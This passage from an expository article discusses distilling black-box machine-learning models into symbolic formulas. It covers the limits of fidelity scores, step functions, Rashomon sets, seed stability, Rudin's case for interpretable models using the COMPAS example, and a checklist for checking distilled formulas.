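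More generally, suppose a formula is exact except in a region that contains a share p of the inputs. Its root-mean-square error in that region, in standard deviations of the output, is

√((1 − R²)/p).

A formula with a fidelity of 0.988, the best average in Crabbe and colleagues' tests, could still be off by 1.1 standard deviations on 1% of inputs, or by 3.5 on 0.1%.

R² can mislead even when it is calculated for the region alone. Where x₁ is above 0.98, the formula is wrong by 1 every time, but it still scores 0.66 because the output varies a lot with x₂. The average error in the region, which is 1, shows the problem much more clearly. Conversely, where the output hardly varies, R² can be low even though the errors are tiny.

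A short formula may match a model less closely for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted global surrogates, either additive models or small decision trees, to black boxes and measured how closely they matched for different subgroups. The gap in fidelity between a subgroup and the average ranged from 0 to 13.5%. Gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers of people from each group. The study did not test symbolic formulas, but a formula search also minimises an average error, and Yao and colleagues point out that one dominant group can skew such a fit in its favour.

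Local surrogates have the same problem on a smaller scale. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a surrogate matched its target much less closely near the input it was supposed to explain than across the whole neighbourhood. Most of the sampled points lay farther out, where the surrogate fit better. The paper recommends keeping the average score but also checking the fit at the input itself and in any region that matters for the explanation's intended use.

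A random sample can miss a rare region. The chance that no query lands in the top 1% is 37% with 100 queries, 13% with 200 and 5% with 300. Mayrhuber and colleagues test explanations written in words on 200 random inputs, so an explanation that left out a jump like this one would pass about one time in eight.

### Steps and thresholds

Random forests and gradient-boosting models such as XGBoost normally compute step functions (*StepDIRECT*, 2022), whereas a formula made of sums, products, sines and exponentials is smooth.

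A short formula can smooth out steps in a black box's output and still fit it closely. Suppose the output rises with one feature as a staircase of ten equal levels, from 0 to 0.9, while the feature runs from 0 to 1. The best straight line has an R² of 0.99, but it predicts the effect of small changes badly. If someone raises the feature by 0.01, the line predicts a rise of about 0.01. The black box's output stays the same about nine times out of ten and otherwise rises by 0.1. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help needs to know where the steps are.

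A longer smooth formula can follow the steps more closely, but it can't remove the largest error. A continuous formula has almost the same value just to the left and right of a jump, while the black box has two different values, so the formula must be wrong by at least half the jump on one side. A steep tanh can imitate a jump, but its partial effect there is huge and depends on how steep the search made it.

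The analyst can instead give the search an operator that compares two numbers. In the example with the jump, this adds only four nodes: a plus sign, the comparison, x₁ and 0.98. But the threshold is harder to fit than other constants. Moving it slightly usually changes none of the predictions in the table, so the slope is zero and a gradient-based optimiser can't adjust it. The search has to find the threshold by mutation.

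Another option is to divide the input space and fit a formula in each part, but the result can be complex. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) analyses a 2022 competition that included a piecewise program called PS-Tree. In one test on synthetic data, PS-Tree was the most accurate entry at every difficulty level, but also the most complex, and it used almost every feature, relevant or not. The paper suggests that it added expressions to fit the noise. A black box's outputs contain no noise, but a piecewise program could add expressions in the same way to fit the many small steps of a random forest.

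*Teaching the Teacher* (2025) controls how smooth the neural network is before distilling it into a formula. This makes sense if people then use the smoother network, but if they keep using the original, the formula describes a different model from the one in use.

To look for jumps, the analyst can vary one feature in small steps while holding the others fixed, then repeat with steps half as large. The largest change in output between neighbouring queries roughly halves if the function is smooth, but stays about the same if there is a jump.

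### Close to the network but no better than a line

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies what a surrogate can lose even when its fidelity is high. The surrogates are linear, and their fidelity R² is what Eshbaugh calls the network's linearity score. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear model on the labels, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The first data set was synthetic, with y = x sin x plus noise and x between −4 and 4. The second contained people's medical insurance costs. These are the R² values:

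| Data | Linearity score | Network on labels | Linear model on labels | Surrogate on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In the insurance case, the surrogate matches the network fairly well but predicts costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage comes from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses.

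That conclusion is plausible, but the surrogate's R² of 0.67 is odd. If a network has learned the true average label at every input, the best linear fit to the network is the same as the best linear fit to the labels. The surrogate should then match the linear model's R² of 0.78. In general, the two fits differ by the best linear fit to the network's errors. To lower the R² from 0.78 to 0.67, that fit to the errors would have to account for 11% of the variance in costs, out of the 13% that the network leaves unexplained. Adding it to the network's predictions would raise their R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Training is unlikely to have missed such an easy improvement, so the surrogate may not have been the best linear fit on the test data. Eshbaugh writes that surrogates did worse than linear models in several cases, but insurance costs are the only such case among the published results.

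A third test used house prices in California. The network was trained only on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. Within that range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's, while in the top 10% of incomes it was 0.086 lower. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both ranges, so fidelity didn't show which of the two predicted better. The same was true of the dark matter formula outside its training range. In the bottom 10% of incomes, the linearity score fell to 0.29. But even 0.65 is not high fidelity, so these results may not apply to surrogates that match their network closely.

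Formulas can do better than these lines. The expression x sin x has four nodes and would keep almost all of the network's advantage on the synthetic data, where a line fails because it is straight. A formula loses only what the allowed operators or the size limit exclude, or what an unfinished search doesn't find.

The variance a formula misses can still be what makes the network better than a simple model. On the insurance data, the network explains 9% more of the variance in costs than the linear model does. A surrogate formula with a fidelity of 0.92 misses 8% of the network's own variance, which is nearly as much, so it could lose most of that advantage. By the triangle inequality, a surrogate would need a fidelity of about 0.99 to guarantee that it beats the linear model. Whether a fidelity score is high enough therefore depends on how much better the black box is than a simple model.

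### Many formulas that fit equally well

The formula that a search returns may have many rivals that fit almost as well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual definition of a Rashomon set, the set of near-equivalent models. If f* is the best model in some class and L is the loss, the set contains every model f in the class with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

For the running example without the jump, the candidates are all formulas of the form ax₁ + bx₁x₂ + cx₃. The loss is the mean squared error, and ε is 0.02, less than 1% of the output's variance. The set includes values of b from 2.58 to 3.42 and values of c from −0.04 to 0.44. Every formula in the set has a strong interaction between x₁ and x₂, but x₃ can raise the output, lower it or have no effect, depending on the formula.

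*Position* (2024) describes Model Class Reliance, which applies this idea by giving a feature's importance as an interval across the near-equivalent models. An analyst can also report only the findings that hold in all of these models. Here, x₁ and x₂ rank above x₃ in every one.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) reports that, for some kinds of model, including sparse decision trees, researchers can now list or represent the whole set of models that fit the data about equally well. For free-form expressions, the set is far too large to list, so symbolic regression tools collect a varied sample instead.

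*Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (Ikeda, Nomura and Hamano, 2026) presents a search that divides the data into clusters and records which cluster each formula fits worst. It keeps the best formula for each combination of worst-fit cluster, node count, and number of exponentials and logarithms. On data that mixed two relationships, a single run found accurate formulas for both. On astronomical data, it found several formulas consistent with known physics.

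Ikeda and colleagues designed the method for data with outliers, where the user has to decide which observations to trust. Distillation data have no measurement errors, so a badly fitted cluster always reflects behavior of the black box that the formula misses. Two formulas that fit worst on different clusters may also be more useful together than either is alone.

*rEGGression* (2025) presents a tool for exploring large collections of formulas, which can come from a Pareto front, from everything a search visited or from several programs. A Pareto front keeps only one formula at each size, so it leaves out near-equal alternatives that the other collections contain.

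Rudin traces the Rashomon effect to noise in the data and notes that it may be weaker in problems without noise. Distillation is such a problem. If one of the allowed formulas matches the black box exactly, enough well-chosen queries will rule out every formula that computes something else. Usually no short formula matches exactly, so there can be several approximations that are wrong on different inputs.

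The analyst can query the black box at inputs where the candidate formulas disagree. In the running example, both 2.15x₁ + 0.2x₃ and x₁(2 + 3x₂) fit very well on records with x₂ between 0 and 0.1. At the input (1, −1, 0), they predict 2.15 and −1 respectively. The black box returns −1, so this query is enough to choose the second formula, if the model's behaviour at such inputs matters.

Cox and colleagues did something similar without new simulations. When formulas of similar accuracy and size gave noticeably different surfaces, they chose the one closest to the surface of a neural network trained on the same data. Their reason was that the network was more accurate and more consistent between runs. This method helps only if the network is accurate in the regions where the formulas differ, which is hard to know where there are few data.

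More queries don't help with the other kind of multiplicity, the Rashomon effect, in which different black-box models perform about equally well. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng propose selecting a few near-optimal models that give features different importance, and explaining those instead of a single model. For symbolic regression, this would mean distilling each selected model into its own formula.

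### Stability across seeds and samples

Repeating a search with new random seeds shows how much of a formula is due to chance. *Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) combined PySR with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a probability distribution, on a physics problem with 64 variables. R² was above 0.996 in seven of the 20 runs, between 0.994 and 0.996 in eight, and below 0.994 in five.

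Formulas with similar scores can still differ. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024) compares the formulas found with different random seeds to test a search guided by a language model, because getting the same formula twice could mean that the model had memorised the answer.

The features in a formula can also change with the random seed. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026) gave the search an optional extra input, calculated from theory. With ten seeds for each target, the input appeared in 14 of 20 formulas for a single resonator and in 15 of 40 for a pair. Neither count is a multiple of ten, so for at least one target in each group, the input appeared with some seeds and not with others. According to the paper, the search can sometimes replace the input with simpler algebra. A reader who judged the input's importance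 by whether it appears would therefore get an answer that depended on the seed.

Some problems give much more stable results. On a simulated lung-cancer problem, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* found the terms for drug clearance and for cells killed by radiotherapy in all 25 runs. The formulas differed mainly in how they approximated the curve of tumour growth. This makes sense, because many functions have a similar shape over a limited range, while few terms can replace a strong product of two features that vary independently.

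*Modeling the Optical Properties of Biological Structures using Symbolic Regression* (2025) chooses a formula based on how often it recurs. It counts how many runs found each formula (its "presence") and how often the formula occurs among all the acceptable results (its "occurrence"). Different ways of writing the same function, such as x₁(2 + 3x₂) and 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, should count as one formula.

Rerunning symbolic regression with new random seeds tests only the stability of the search. *Bias and Variance Analysis of Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods* warns that even small changes in the training data can lead to very different formulas. In distillation, testing for this sensitivity means drawing a new query table for each run.

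### Explain the model or replace it

Because explanations of a black box can go wrong in all these ways, it may be better to use a readable model instead. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should always do so for decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

Rudin's central argument is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

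A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so it may not use race beyond those correlations. An analyst with access to the model could test this by changing one input and holding the rest fixed, but that may be impossible when the model is proprietary.

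Complicated models also cause practical problems that explaining them doesn't solve. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of the inputs, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. With five inputs, 5% of forms would. A five-feature surrogate doesn't reduce the risk of typing errors if the court still uses the original model.

Rudin denies that a readable model has to be less accurate. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. In a project on New York's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did.

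In the 2025 paper, Rudin argues from theory that noise makes complex models generalise poorly, which pushes analysts towards simpler ones and leaves many models about equally good. If the set of equally good models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it probably contains a simple model, since simple functions can approximate many complex ones. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) also says that a large Rashomon set often means an interpretable model can do as well as any black box. The argument applies to noisy tabular data such as medical or criminal records. Rudin excludes problems such as image recognition and language, where the right answer is nearly certain given the input and neural networks do far better.

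*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This argument conflicts with Rudin's position only where a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model.

Selbæk and Hammer tried to measure what is at stake. They turned explanations into predictors by reading off each feature's effect and adding up the effects, without fitting anything except the overall level. If an explanation describes the model well, the sum should predict well. They used four kinds of black box, each tuned for its data set. The table gives the average ranking scores against the true labels (0.5 is chance):

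| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model fitted to the labels | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the labels | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The spline model, which adds up one smooth curve per feature, is the readable alternative. It does worse than the black box by 0.017, and the SHAP predictor comes within 0.005 of it. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and reveals almost as much as the readable model would. They say this is some evidence against Rudin's position but doesn't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest a decision.

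The same numbers can support Rudin's argument. None of the explanations in the table can express interactions, so they leave out what Selbæk and Hammer say gives the black box its remaining lead over the spline model, much as Eshbaugh's surrogate did on the insurance data. If someone's result depends on an interaction, their explanation will be incomplete even when the prediction is accurate. Similar ranking scores also don't mean similar predictions. Across all 13 real data sets, the SHAP predictor reproduced only about 80% of the variance in the black boxes' outputs.

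A formula could do better in either role, because it can include products of variables. It might close some of the 0.017 gap if fitted to the labels, or describe the interactions that the additive explanations miss if fitted to the black box. Selbæk and Hammer tested neither. Cava Lab's *Intelligible Predictive Models*, a research group's overview of its work on medical records, reports that symbolic regression performs as well as or better than leading black boxes on many tasks, with simpler expressions. However, this claim rests on a 2021 benchmark.

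For a new model that will affect people's lives, Rudin's advice to try a readable model first is sound, since trying one takes little effort. That advice doesn't help a regulator who has to find out what an existing black box does. In some cases, a distilled formula that passes strict checks can replace the model it came from. Decisions then come from the formula itself, so it is no longer an approximate explanation of another model.

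### Checking a formula

The analyst can look for most of these losses with a few thousand extra queries:

1. **Query fresh points.** Compare the formula with the black box on inputs that the search never used. If n random queries show no error above a chosen tolerance, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/n of inputs have one. With 3,000 queries, that is 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the query distribution, so it says nothing about inputs outside that range.
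2. **Find the largest errors.** List the inputs where the errors are largest, because what they have in common often shows what the formula is missing. An optimiser can search for still larger errors, but it will probably miss a narrow jump, since the error is flat everywhere around it.
3. **Map the residuals.** Subtract the formula from the black box and average the difference by region. The regions must be small enough. With ten equal bins along x₁, the jump of 1 appears as an average of 0.1 in the last bin, and with 50 bins as 0.5. A small decision tree fitted to the differences can find the rule "x₁ above 0.98" by itself. It also helps to average the differences by groups such as age or sex, even if the formula doesn't use those features.
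4. **Repeat the search.** Change the seed, the query table and, in some runs, the operators, and retrain the black box if possible. Report the partial effects that keep their sign.
5. **Fit a formula directly to the labels.** Use the same operators and size limit, then compare this formula, the distilled one and the black box on labels that none of them has seen.

The last comparison helps the analyst decide which model to use. If the direct formula predicts about as well as the black box, there is little reason to keep the black box. If the distilled formula predicts better than the direct one, the network has probably helped by smoothing out noise or supplying extra data points. If the direct formula predicts better than the distilled one but worse than the black box, as the linear model did on the insurance data, the distilled formula has lost the network's advantage. It may still describe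 the network better, but it is a poor choice for making predictions.
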